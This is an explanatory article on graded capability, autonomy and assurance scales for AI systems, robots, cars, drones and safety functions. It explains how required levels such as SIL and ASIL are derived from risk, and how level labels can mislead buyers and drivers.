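# Graded capability and assurance levels for AI systems: how they are set, how they are used, and where they mislead

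## What a level is, and why systems are graded instead of passed or failed

A graded scale is an ordered set of levels, each with stated requirements, that people use to assess a system instead of passing or failing it. Process plants, carmakers and space agencies have used such scales for decades, and researchers and companies have recently begun writing them for AI models, AI agents and robots. Some grade what a system can do, some grade how well the evidence supports its safety, and a few are meant to grade both.

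Suppose a retailer owns a one-armed, wheeled robot that picks boxes from shelves in a fenced part of a warehouse. It has worked there for a year, drops very little and has hurt nobody. The retailer now wants to use it on a shop floor, restocking shelves while customers walk about. Is the robot safe?

Much of the robot's safety in the warehouse comes from the fence, because only a few trained staff go inside and the robot stops when the gate opens. The shop has neither safeguard. The robot's clean record is also less reassuring than one would hope. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from the robotics group SparkLab and several universities in China and Hong Kong, points out that an absence of recorded harm may reflect limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or chance. Even an emergency stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load,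 for example if it freezes while holding a crate over a pushchair. In the survey's example of a similar warehouse picking robot, evidence for certain workspaces, payloads and kinds of object can support a claim about the robot, but that claim does not automatically carry over to public environments.

The system is safe for these boxes behind this fence. It is probably safe at a lower speed in the shop at night, when the shop is empty. Nobody has evidence yet about whether it is safe there on a Saturday afternoon. A single rating of "safe" or "unsafe" would be wrong about at least one of these three cases.

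Safety engineers changed their minds in this way some time ago. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, describes a move from the belief that a system is either safe or unsafe to a continuum of risk that runs from absolute safety to certain catastrophe. With grading, the shop manager still either lets the robot out or keeps it in, but first asks how much this particular use demands and whether the evidence shows that the robot meets that demand.

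### The terms

The *required level* is the level a system must meet for a given use, and the *achieved level* is the level the evidence shows it has met. Most mistakes with graded scales come from confusing the two, which is easy to do because a label such as "level 2" can refer to either.

The required level need not be the top one. In *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025) grade what users know about an AI system on four levels. They expect that level 1, 2 or 3 will often be the right target. In their example, an analyst working on nuclear non-proliferation needs much more from a system that answers questions about nuclear science than a curious student does.

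A *threshold* is the measured value or finding at which a system moves from one level to the next. For the shop robot, it might be a set rate of unintended contacts per thousand hours, or an independent laboratory's confirmation that the arm stops within a given distance.

The *operating domain* is the set of places, tasks, users and conditions that a claim about a system covers. ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the standard vocabulary for self-driving features, gives examples such as heavy traffic on freeways with fully controlled access and a city centre with an electronic boundary around it. The warehouse robot's domain is the fenced aisles, the box sizes it has handled and the staff who work there.

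*Residual risk* is what remains after all safeguards are in place. It is never zero, and a good scale states how much is acceptable. JARUS, a group of aviation authorities that drafts common rules for drones, sets a target of less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) takes that figure from crewed aviation, arguing that the public already accepts it.

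*Capability* is what a system can do. *Autonomy* is how much of the job it does without a person, including whether the system or a person takes over when something goes wrong. A system can easily have a lot of one and little of the other. A robot that can pick any box in the building but waits for a technician to approve each movement has high capability and little autonomy, while an automatic door has little capability and high autonomy.

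Neither word covers safety. Two other terms do, and JARUS defines them most clearly. *Integrity* is how good a safeguard is at reducing risk. *Assurance* is the degree of certainty that the safeguard has that integrity. Suppose the shop robot has a device that limits its arm speed near people. If nobody has tested the limiter, its integrity may be high, but its assurance is low. If a laboratory has tested it exhaustively and found that it fails to engage half the time, its assurance is high, but its integrity is poor. Neither robot should go near customers, but the first needs a test and the second needs a redesign. JARUS does not let one quality make up for the other, so a safeguard with medium integrity and low assurance counts as low overall.

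The point about assurance confuses people because "high assurance" sounds like praise. On Steinmetz and colleagues' scale, a high score likewise means that people know the system's performance well, even though that performance may be bad. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose levels for audits of the leading AI companies in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and they note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

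Levels also only give an order. Level 4 is higher than level 2, but it is not twice as much of anything. Safety integrity levels (SILs), which grade how rarely a safety function may fail, illustrate this because they are defined by numbers. For equipment that runs continuously, SIL 2 covers between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million. SIL 4 covers between one in a hundred million and one in a billion, so the step from 2 to 4 is a factor of a hundred. Most scales have no such numbers, so the size of a step can't be stated at all. Adding levels therefore gives wrong results. Redmill reports hearing that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3" from someone working to a standard that had no such rule.

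### Eight scales and what each one grades

The scales in use differ greatly in age and standing. Technology readiness levels are among the oldest. The National Academies' *Definitions for Technology Readiness Levels* traces them to NASA, which introduced seven levels in the 1980s, and the scale later grew to nine. Safety integrity levels are part of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, and of several related standards. Aviation authorities use JARUS's drone levels when deciding whether to authorize flights. Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023 as a company policy for its own models.

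Three of the AI scales are recent proposals. Brundage and colleagues published their AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. McGregor, Nathani and colleagues (2025) drew up the R0–R5 scale in *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. That scale is still at version 0.1, so it is probably not settled. The SparkLab survey of July 2026 proposes the T0–T5 scale for robots as a tool for analysis, not certification.

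| Scale | Levels | What a level grades |
|---|---|---|
| Driving automation levels | 0–5 | How a design divides the driving between person and system |
| Safety integrity levels (SIL) | 1–4 | How rarely a safety function may fail dangerously |
| Technology readiness levels (TRL) | 1–9 | How far a technology has come from basic research to proven use |
| Specific assurance and integrity levels (SAIL) | I–VI | How firmly a drone operator must keep a flight under control, and prove it |
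| AI Assurance Levels (AAL) | 1–4 | How much confidence an audit of an AI company justifies |
| MLCommons ladder | R0–R5 | Which reliability properties an AI agent has shown on one task |
| AI Safety Levels (ASL) | 1 upwards | Which safeguards a model needs, given how dangerous its capabilities are |
| Trustworthy embodied intelligence levels | T0–T5 | How strong a claim the evidence supports about a robot in one job and setting |

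"Level 4" means something different on nearly every row. For technology readiness it is an early stage, and *Appendix VIII* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) puts laboratory demonstrations at around that level. A driving feature at level 4 does all the driving within its operating domain and brings the car to a safe stop by itself if something breaks. A SIL 4 function may fail dangerously at most about once in a hundred million hours. An agent at R4 has shown that it resists attackers. Brundage and colleagues considered an AAL-4 audit infeasible when they described it.

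Levels with similar names can measure different things. AI Assurance Levels grade an auditor's confidence, while AI Safety Levels grade the precautions that a model requires. Even a single name can cover several scales. Redmill compared three standards that used integrity levels and found that each derived them differently, so a safety integrity level (SIL) is close to meaningless without the name of its standard.

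### Why people grade

The most common reason for grading systems is to keep effort in proportion to risk. Under JARUS's method, the operator of a drone flying over a large city near an airport has to show the authority more evidence than the operator of the same drone flying below 50 feet at a closed test range. A single pass mark would be too strict for the test flight or too lenient for the city flight. The cost of the highest-level audits would also be hard to justify for every model. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year.

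Grading also allows limited use of a system before anyone has proved everything about it. McGregor and colleagues want deployers to be able to see that an agent works in ordinary circumstances but has not yet been shown to withstand an attack. They give the example of an agent that cannot keep secrets, which may still be useful if its deployer is careful about what information it can reach and who can talk to it. Similarly, the retailer could run the robot in the shop only at night. A pass-or-fail rule would force deployers to either wait for full proof or go ahead without it, and commercial pressure would probably push them to go ahead.

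Levels also provide a common language. Technology readiness levels caught on partly because they let a purchaser compare the maturity of quite different technologies in the same terms. For drones, the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) added the current version of JARUS's method to its accepted means of compliance through *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), so an operator in Lisbon and an inspector in Warsaw can refer to the same six levels. McGregor and colleagues want a shared benchmark to play a similar role for buyers of AI agents. It would narrow the field, so a buyer could spend its own testing budget on a few candidates and on the risks specific to its business.

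Grading gives developers a next target. A drone maker can look up what a given SAIL requires and design towards it, whereas a verdict of "fail" gives an engineer little to work with. But developers who can aim at a level can also train for the test, so McGregor and colleagues plan to withhold some details of their benchmarks and refresh the data.

Finally, good assessors are scarce. AI agents are coming into use for thousands of different tasks, and a serious benchmark for each task, covering every property that matters, would take immense effort. MLCommons plans to build the test for each level only after some agent appears to have reached the level below. An agent's security matters little if it cannot do the job, so assessors first test whether it can, which takes less work, and leave the more demanding tests until there is a reason to run them.

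These are mostly the aims of the people who designed the scales, not measured benefits. Redmill, who had seen integrity levels in use, was lukewarm about the need for them. An engineer who has done the risk analysis properly already has a target failure rate and could simply state it. That seems right where a level stands for one number. It is less convincing for a scale such as SAIL, where each level sets the requirements for 17 safety objectives, from maintenance to human error, which are too many to list in every discussion.

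### What a label leaves out

A level is useful because it condenses a long file into one symbol. But the symbol omits the conditions recorded in the file, and people usually share the symbol alone.

Redmill observed that suppliers had begun to advertise industrial parts by safety integrity level (SIL), such as a "SIL 3 pump", although a SIL applies to a safety function in a particular system and a pump on a shelf has no such function yet. Buyers would reuse a part in a second system because both systems called for the same SIL. Redmill considered this dangerous because a small difference between the two applications, perhaps one nobody notices, can invalidate the safety argument.

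A level can also leave out the property that matters most. SILs concern how often a system fails, not how fast it recovers. Redmill recounts an incident in which an air traffic control system crashed during routine testing after a momentary loss of power. Restarting and recalibrating it took about an hour, during which the controllers had no radar and no working backup except an antiquated radio.

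Labels also go out of date. Companies constantly change their AI models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Readiness levels have a milder form of this problem. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, from the US research organisation MITRE, recommends them as a shorthand but says that expert judgement must accompany them.

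On the T0–T5 scale, a level applies to one configuration of a robot doing a stated task in a stated setting under stated supervision, so the same robot may have different levels for different jobs. If the warehouse robot's data sheet gives only "T3", the shop manager still has to ask which software it was running, which boxes it was picking, who was standing nearby and when the level was last checked.

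## Scales of capability and autonomy, and why they do not measure safety

The best-known scale of autonomy is the one for cars, and several robot scales are partly based on it. It classifies cars by which parts of the driving they are designed to do. It does not measure how well they do them, though people often assume it does.

### Who drives, who takes over and where

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (SAE J3016) defines six levels by the roles of the person and the driving system. The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of steering, controlling speed and watching the road, but not deciding where to go. The *fallback* is the response when something breaks or the car leaves its operating domain. Under an earlier edition's definition (SAE International, 2016), the user or the system must then either keep driving or bring the car to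 a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop on the hard shoulder.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | User, when the system asks | Limited |
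| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full | System | System | System | Any road a person could manage |

The biggest change for the driver comes between Levels 2 and 3. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. The car keeps its lane and its distance on a congested freeway, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take control with or without a warning. At Level 3 the system also monitors the road, so the user may look away but must respond when the system prompts them. A Level 3 system can do all the driving in its domain, but it still needs a person because it may be unable to handle every breakdown. A Level 4 system can drive in its domain without a person to step in, and a Level 5 system can do the same without limits on the domain.

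A level applies to the feature that is switched on, not to the car. The same car may be at Level 2 on the freeway, Level 1 when the driver uses only adaptive cruise control, and Level 0 in town.

A feature's level also depends on its design, not its performance, so a road test cannot determine it. Under J3016, a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is negligent but is still the driver. A feature designed to drive one route and handle its own breakdowns is Level 4 even if it drives badly. An older SAE summary sheet, *automated driving*, describes the levels as "descriptive rather than normative".

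### A shuttle and a car

A driverless shuttle that runs up and down one street at 12 miles an hour is at Level 4. A private car whose owner can use its lane-keeping and speed-control feature on any road is at Level 2. These levels do not show which vehicle is safer.

A vehicle's autonomy level does not measure how safe it is. A shuttle would have the same level whether it braked too readily and hit nobody for years or failed to see cyclists at dusk. The same is true of a car whose driver may be alert and catch each mistake, or may be watching a film.

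Crash records would give only limited help. Suppose the shuttle had one injury crash in 50,000 miles and the car had one in 500,000. The car looks ten times safer per mile, but most of its miles may have been on freeways, where there are no pedestrians. A fair test would run both vehicles on the shuttle's street, but it would not measure safety on the freeway, where the shuttle cannot go.

Some of the most useful safety equipment does not count towards a level. J3016 excludes automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control because they operate only briefly and do not change the driver's role. A carmaker could prevent many crashes by adding both to a Level 0 car without raising its level.

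A higher level of automation can increase risk. Moving a feature from Level 2 to Level 3 means the driver no longer has to watch the road while it is engaged. Whether this makes the car safer depends on how well the system watches compared with the driver, and on how quickly a driver who has been reading can take over. Anyone who grants a road permit or buys a fleet has to assess this separately from the level.

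### The Chinese humanoid standard

Scales for cars can be based on how a person and the machine divide one task, driving. Robots do many different jobs, such as welding, carrying trays or helping a patient out of bed, so most robot scales grade general abilities instead.

The most detailed of these scales is a standard for humanoid robots that the China Institute of Electronics released in May 2025. It grades robots from L1 to L5 on four dimensions. Xu, Guo and colleagues, in *Research Progress on Embodied Intelligent Robots*, summarise what each step requires:

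| Dimension | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and cognition | One kind of sensing | Combines several senses | Understands a scene | Understands across fields | Builds its own knowledge |
| Decision and learning | Follows rules | Simple reasoning | Plans tasks and learns | Transfers knowledge | Improves itself |
| Execution | Basic movement | Coordinates several tasks | Uses tools | Complex manipulation | Human-like dexterity |
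| Collaboration and interaction | Responds to one kind of input | Understands several kinds | Recognises emotions | Adapts to the individual | Coordinates in groups |

None of these twenty steps concerns how hard the robot may hit someone, how often it falls over or how fast it stops. A robot moves up a level on interaction when it can recognise emotions, but that does not make it less likely to fall on someone. A higher level on execution may well bring more danger, since a robot that can use a knife ranks above one that cannot.

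China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) reports that the standard includes a general safety baseline, along with 22 primary indicators, more than 100 technical terms and a guide to typical applications. But the baseline is a minimum for every robot, and a robot's level reflects its intelligence and skill.

The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center led the drafting. Its partners included UBTech and Unitree, which sell the kind of robot that the standard grades. Involving manufacturers is reasonable because they know the technology best, but they also have an interest in a scale on which their own products do well.

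A tester can measure a robot against the 22 indicators, but a company can apparently grade its own robot. China Daily describes the indicators as a reference for companies that are designing products, comparing performance and declaring capabilities, and mentions no outside examiner.

*Embodied AI*, a report from MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, warns that humanoids in impressive demonstrations seldom act on their own. Usually someone has programmed the movements in advance or is controlling the robot remotely. A level based on such a demonstration would partly measure the operator's ability, so an outside examiner would be worth having.

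### AgiBot's two scales

In 2024 AgiBot, a Shanghai maker of humanoid robots, presented a five-stage roadmap for its technology, labelled G1 to G5. That October the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Association published a grading guide with the same labels. Xu and colleagues credit the guide to the association and not to any company, so AgiBot's role in it, if any, is unclear.

In the association's version, a G1 robot relies on preset rules or simple sensing and does basic work in a restricted setting. Robots at G2 and G3 combine several senses, adapt to changes and learn from data. Robots at G4 and G5 have general intelligence, make independent decisions and carry out complex tasks. These descriptions of stages in a technology don't by themselves specify what a robot must do to pass each level, so two engineers could easily disagree about whether a robot "adapts to changes" well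 enough for G2.

AgiBot has since moved to a new scale, from L1 to L5, which its co-founder and president, Peng Zhihui, proposed in May 2026. The scale is based on the robot's body and on its intelligence in movement, interaction and work. Robots at L1 and L2 mostly follow rules or use assisted skills, and from L3 they act autonomously within a whole setting. According to *产业碎片化催生“通用语言”需求，Arm推出机器人能力分级框架* (李, 2026), AgiBot said that grading helps the industry judge whether a robot is really ready to enter a working process.

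A robot may have all the skills for a job and still be unfit to do it next to people. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, the survey behind the T0–T5 scale, similarly notes that a task-completion rate counts a job as a success whether it was done safely or dangerously.

The new labels also add to the confusion between scales. "L3" on a brochure could now refer to a level on AgiBot's scale, on the China Institute of Electronics' scale, or on one proposed by researchers Yequan Wang and Aixin Sun, in which an L3 robot handles a broad range of tasks under certain conditions.

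### Arm's framework

Arm, the British company whose processor designs are used in most of the world's phones, announced its Robotics Capability Framework in September 2026. It has six levels, from RL0 to RL5: reactive, deliberative, adaptive, contextual, cognitive and self-improving.

*Roboty dostały skalę od 0 do 5* (2026), a report on the Polish technology site Spider's Web, gives an ordinary factory robot as an example of RL0. A sensor detects a part, and the arm makes its programmed movement, puts the part down and returns to the start. The robot may be very fast and precise, but if its surroundings change in a way nobody planned for, it does not find another way to do the job. At RL1, the robot begins to plan before it acts.

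All else being equal, RL5 is probably the level at which a robot's safety is hardest to vouch for. A self-improving robot may behave differently next month from how it behaved in the laboratory, so the evidence for its safety goes out of date faster than it would for a robot that always makes the same movement behind a fence. Engineers can test that simpler robot about as thoroughly as they can test anything.

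Arm more or less accepts this. Its chief architect, Richard Grisenthwaite, writes in a manifesto quoted in GamesBeat's *Robotics Capability Framework* that the same capability claim can imply different risks depending on the robot's body, task, surroundings, supervision and way of failing. He adds that a fixed industrial machine may be most valuable when it is predictable and tightly bounded. Arm therefore pairs the capability level with a profile covering areas such as perception, manipulation, learning, safety and security.

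No test currently determines an RL level. Arm presents the framework as a starting point for others to develop and says it does not standardise performance. Rubén Lirio of the testing company Dekra, a supporter quoted by GamesBeat, wants baseline requirements and independent third-party certification, because a robot's safety depends on its task, its risks and its environment. His argument is sound, although Dekra would presumably like to sell that certification.

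Arm has its own commercial interest in the framework. Henry's *Arm brings the ecosystem together to build and define the next phase* gives Arm's estimate that the market for computing in robots, vehicles and similar machines will be worth $200 billion a year in the 2030s. The framework is also meant to link each level to technical requirements such as memory, power and where the computing takes place. If higher levels need more computing, Arm, which designs processors, benefits from a scale that encourages customers to want higher levels.

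Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, told 李 that companies promote their own scales partly to gain influence over the industry. Whoever leads the drafting has a chance to make its own technical approach an option for everyone. Arm's Dermot O'Driscoll said the company does not want to replace or compete with existing standards. Both may be right, since a company can sincerely want common terms and also prefer to define them itself.

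### Where grading stands in China's national system

The Chinese humanoid standard of 2025 is an association standard, which companies adopt voluntarily. In February 2026 a technical committee of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a larger national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, with input from more than 120 research institutes, companies and users. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the system's six parts: common foundations, intelligence and computing, limbs and components, complete systems, applications, and safety and ethics.

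Safety and ethics therefore have a separate part. A robot maker that earned a high intelligence grade would still have to meet the safety standards.

Sources conflict on whether China's national project on grading embodied intelligence survives. SESEC lists it as cancelled, while projects on evaluation and on general requirements for trustworthiness were at the drafting stage. Xu and colleagues, writing in mid-2026, describe the grading project as still in development. In September the Beijing centre told 李 that an industry standard for grading humanoids, based on the centre's earlier work, had gone forward for review, and that national grading projects were under way. The sources agree that China was still working towards a national grade for these robots, and the 2025 standard remained voluntary.

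### How drivers read the labels

There is good evidence that people overestimate what partly automated cars can do. It comes mainly from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund.

*What's in a name?*, a 2020 paper by Eric Teoh of the institute, reports a survey of about 2,000 American drivers. He asked them what they thought was safe to do while using five driving systems, and they heard only the systems' names. All five were Level 2, so the driver had to keep watching the road. Yet 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", Tesla's system, compared with 33 per cent or fewer for each of the others. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, and about 3 per cent thought so for the other systems.

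Many drivers who regularly use Level 2 systems evidently share this misunderstanding, despite their experience. In 2022, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the same institute published a survey of 604 people who regularly used one of three such systems. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53 per cent said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42 per cent for Autopilot and 12 per cent for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

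These surveys are indirect evidence about graded scales, because they measure what people say rather than what they do on the road, and are more about brand names than level numbers, which few drivers ever see. But the differences between systems at the same level would be hard to explain if drivers were judging by the level. The name, the advertising and the feel of the car seem to matter more.

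Liza Dixon's 2020 article *Autonowashing* takes its title from greenwashing and applies the word to marketing claims that misrepresent how much human supervision a partly automated product needs. A company can make such claims without misstating the product's level. For example, it can give a Level 2 system a name that suggests Level 4 and still put the correct instructions in the manual.

Nobody seems to have run comparable surveys on robot levels, which are too new. The risk of misunderstanding may be greater with robots, because a shopper who meets a humanoid in a store aisle has had no training comparable to driving lessons and has not read a manual. The shopper may see "L4 intelligence" on the robot and assume that someone has checked whether it is safe to stand next to.

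### The case for dropping levels

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the US military stop using levels of autonomy. Its members had reviewed the scales from earlier military studies and found them of little help to designers. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, they argued that levels draw attention to the computer, but success depends on how well the computer and its operator work together.

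The board also objected that levels imply that a machine runs at one level for a whole mission. A drone might fly itself to an area, let an operator choose what to film and then hand over the landing, so any single level would be wrong for most of the flight. The board wanted designers to ask which decisions to delegate to the machine, at which stage of the mission, and with what trade-offs.

SAE J3016, first issued in January 2014, after the board's report, avoids part of this criticism. Its levels apply to the feature in use, so the level can change during a trip, and they define the person's role as well as the system's. But they do not measure how well the two work together. Level 3 means that the user must take over when asked, but it does not indicate whether the request will come early enough or whether the user will understand what is going on.

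Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended levels of automation in a 2018 article, *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design*. She argued that designers have to divide each function between person and machine whether or not they call that division a level. Experiments had shown that the division affects how well operators follow events and how quickly they recover when the automation fails.

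Levels also help settle who is responsible for what. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives drivers plain instructions by sorting trips by what the person must do. On some trips you must drive the whole way, on others you must drive if prompted, either to stay safe or just to reach your destination, and on the rest you need not drive at all. SAE's summary sheet describes the levels as technical, not legal, so legislators and courts still have to decide who pays after a crash, but they can start from a clear description of roles.

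The board's criticism seems right for people designing a machine, and the defence for people who have to tell a driver what to do. Neither side claims that a level measures safety.

Most of the robot scales copy the numbered levels used for automated cars but leave out the division of responsibility between person and machine. An L3 rating under the Chinese humanoid standard means that the robot can plan a task and use tools. Our shop manager cannot tell from the rating whether an employee has to watch the robot, or who steps in when it drops a crate. Arm puts the human role in the profile rather than the level, so an RL rating does not include this information either.

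## Deriving the required level from the risk

Engineers who design safeguards start from the harm a machine could do, not from how capable or independent it is. They estimate how often the harm would happen without the safeguard, decide how often would be tolerable, and work out how reliable the safeguard must be to reduce the harm to that frequency. That reliability determines the required level, which applies to the safeguard's function rather than to the machine.

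The usual method comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. Its first edition dates from 1998 (Lundteigen, *Functional Safety*, 2026). Some industries have their own standards based on it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

Consider a pressure vessel in a chemical plant. An ordinary control system keeps the pressure in range, and the vessel may burst if that system fails. Coleman, in *Avoiding SIL Misconceptions*, describes a typical safeguard: a sensor measures the pressure, a small computer decides whether it is too high, and a valve opens to release it. Engineers can find out how reliable this safeguard must be in five steps:

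1. Identify the hazard. The control system fails, the pressure climbs and the vessel bursts.
2. Estimate how often this would happen without the safeguard. Suppose the answer is 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years.
3. Set a tolerable frequency. Suppose the company accepts 0.00005 bursts a year, or one in 20,000 years.
4. Divide the first frequency by the second. The safeguard must reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in 2,000 demands, a probability of 0.0005.
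5. Look up the level. A probability of 0.0005 falls between 0.0001 and 0.001, which is SIL 3.

IEC 61508 has two tables for the last step, which are combined here. The risk reduction factors come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024).

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
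| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The probability on demand applies to safeguards needed at most once a year, such as the one on the vessel. The hourly rate applies to functions that work continuously or are needed more often, such as the shop robot's speed limiter. The two columns agree for a safeguard that has to act once a year. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 yearly demands fails about once in 10 million hours, and both figures mark the lower edge of SIL 3.

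The division in step 4 works only if the safeguard fails independently of the control system. If both rely on the same pressure sensor, one broken sensor could cause the dangerous pressure and also hide it from the safeguard. We could then infer very little about the actual risk from the factor of 2,000.

Other protection lowers the required level. Suppose the plant adds a mechanical disc that gives way under high pressure and prevents nine bursts in ten by itself. The electronic safeguard then only needs to reduce the risk by a factor of 200, which is SIL 2. Coleman notes that alarms and human operators are often enough, and recommends an electronic safety system or a redesign only where the plant still needs to reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten. A plant cannot claim that a single electronic system fails less often than once in 100,000 demands, so if it needs more reliability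 than that, it has to change the process or add separate protection.

The level is also less precise than the calculation behind it. A safeguard at the weak end of SIL 3 may fail once in 1,000 demands, and the vessel would then burst about once in 10,000 years, twice as often as the company accepts. The engineers therefore have to give their supplier the required limit of one failure in 2,000 demands as well as the level.

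Step 3 is a value judgement. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, does not prescribe a SIL for any particular function or require one method of finding it. Lundteigen writes that authorities, companies or society set the limit, depending on the sector. If the company in the example accepted one burst every 5,000 years, the required level would fall to SIL 2, even though the vessel would be just as dangerous.

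British law makes this harder because it requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Redmill points out that nobody knows what is practicable until the designers have compared the options and their costs, and by then the SIL has set the target. A company can meet its SIL and still fall short of its legal duty if, for example, a safer valve would have cost little more.

### How cars and aircraft do it

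Step 2 is difficult for carmakers because a fault in the steering software might cause a pile-up or nothing, depending on the traffic and the driver. The British motor industry's 1994 guidelines avoided this problem by grading only how well the people in the car could control it after a failure. Redmill lists the five grades, from "nuisance only" at level 0 to "uncontrollable" at level 4.

ISO 26262, the current functional safety standard for road vehicles, uses three ratings for each hazardous event:

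- *Severity*, from 1 for light or moderate injuries to 3 for injuries that people may well not survive.
- *Exposure*, from 1 for situations that hardly ever arise to 4 for those that make up more than a tenth of operating time.
- *Controllability*, from 1 if nearly everyone could avoid the harm to 3 if more than one person in ten could not.

The standard uses a table to turn these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), but adding them up gives the same answer. A total of 10 is ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. Below 7, the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. If any rating is zero, the event needs no ASIL.

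Aviation sets the level by severity alone. Under DO-178C, the standard that authorities accept for airborne software, the level depends on the worst failure condition to which the software could contribute. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft. Levels B, C and D cover hazardous, major and minor conditions, and Level E is for software with no effect on safety. A developer must meet 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D.

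| Scale | Lightest to strictest | What determines the level | What the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (SIL) | 1 to 4 | Gap between expected and tolerable frequency of harm | A target failure rate and a matching rigour of development |
| ISO 26262 (ASIL) | A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability | Rigour of development, with failure-rate targets for hardware at the higher levels |
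| DO-178C (software level) | E to A | Severity of the failure condition | A set of development objectives, with no failure rate for the software |

Level A is therefore the strictest level for aircraft software, while ASIL A is the least strict ASIL for cars. One scale can't be reliably converted into another because they have different inputs. Labels can be inconsistent even within one industry. Railways use SILs, and Abbott Risk Consulting's *Safety Integrity within Engineering Safety Management* (2022) notes that "SIL 0" meant the lowest grade of safety software in one railway standard and not safety-related in two others.

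The choice of method can change the level assigned to the shop robot, although none of these standards was written for such a robot. Suppose its speed limiter fails and the arm knocks a heavy crate onto a child. On a Saturday afternoon, the severity is 3, the exposure is 4 because customers are always near, and the controllability is 3 because few people could get out of the way, which gives ASIL D. If the robot works only at night, when a cleaner walks past for less than 1 per cent of the time, the exposure falls to 2 and the level to ASIL B. IEC 61508 would also give a lower level at night, because the arm would hit people less often. A method based only on severity would give the same level at both times, because the crate would do as much damage.

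### Why software changed what a level demands

Before the 1980s, plants built the logic of their safety systems from electromechanical relays. Relays wear out, and engineers could use records of past relay failures to estimate roughly how often a whole circuit would fail.

When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems. Lundteigen summarises their reasons. Software was harder to understand and check than wiring, a fault could stay hidden for years until an unusual condition triggered it, and a small change could introduce a new fault. There was also no agreed way to develop software for such critical uses. Industry adopted the controllers anyway, because they could diagnose their own faults and handle operations too large and complex for relays.

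But software does not wear out. It fails because somebody made a mistake in the specification, design or code, and it will fail again whenever the same conditions recur. Engineers call these failures *systematic*, as opposed to the *random* failures of ageing hardware. Records of worn-out parts don't help predict systematic failures, and it isn't practical to test software for long enough to confirm the rates in the table.

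The standards still require more from software that does a more important job. Because its failure rate could not be measured, they prescribe how carefully people must develop it. At SIL 1, according to Redmill, this means a recognised quality system, documented and repeatable processes, thorough checking, and independent assessment. Higher SILs require more rigour. In aviation, tests of Level C software must run every statement in the code. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A the developer must also show that each condition within a decision can change that decision's outcome.

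A SIL therefore sets both a failure rate and a way of working, and the link between them is mostly a matter of judgement. IEC's draft acknowledges that nobody can, in general, quantify the probability of systematic failures, and that its requirements for avoiding these failures rest on industrial experience. Yet under the draft, a developer who meets all the requirements may claim that the safety function has reached its target failure rate.

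### Redmill's objections

Redmill thinks this last step is a mistake, or at least encourages one. He cites Hamilton and Rees, who warn against concluding that a system is SIL 3 because the customer needed SIL 3 and the developers followed the SIL 3 process. An assessor can confirm that the developers followed the process, which is a good reason to have more confidence in the system but does not show how often it will fail dangerously.

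Abbott Risk Consulting makes the same point about railways. A system developed to SIL 2 may turn out to be as safe as one would expect at SIL 4, and a system developed to SIL 4 may be no safer than one would expect at SIL 2. The firm advises against writing that a product "is SIL 4" and suggests instead describing the functions the product can perform, the standard behind the claim, and the installation and maintenance the claim depends on.

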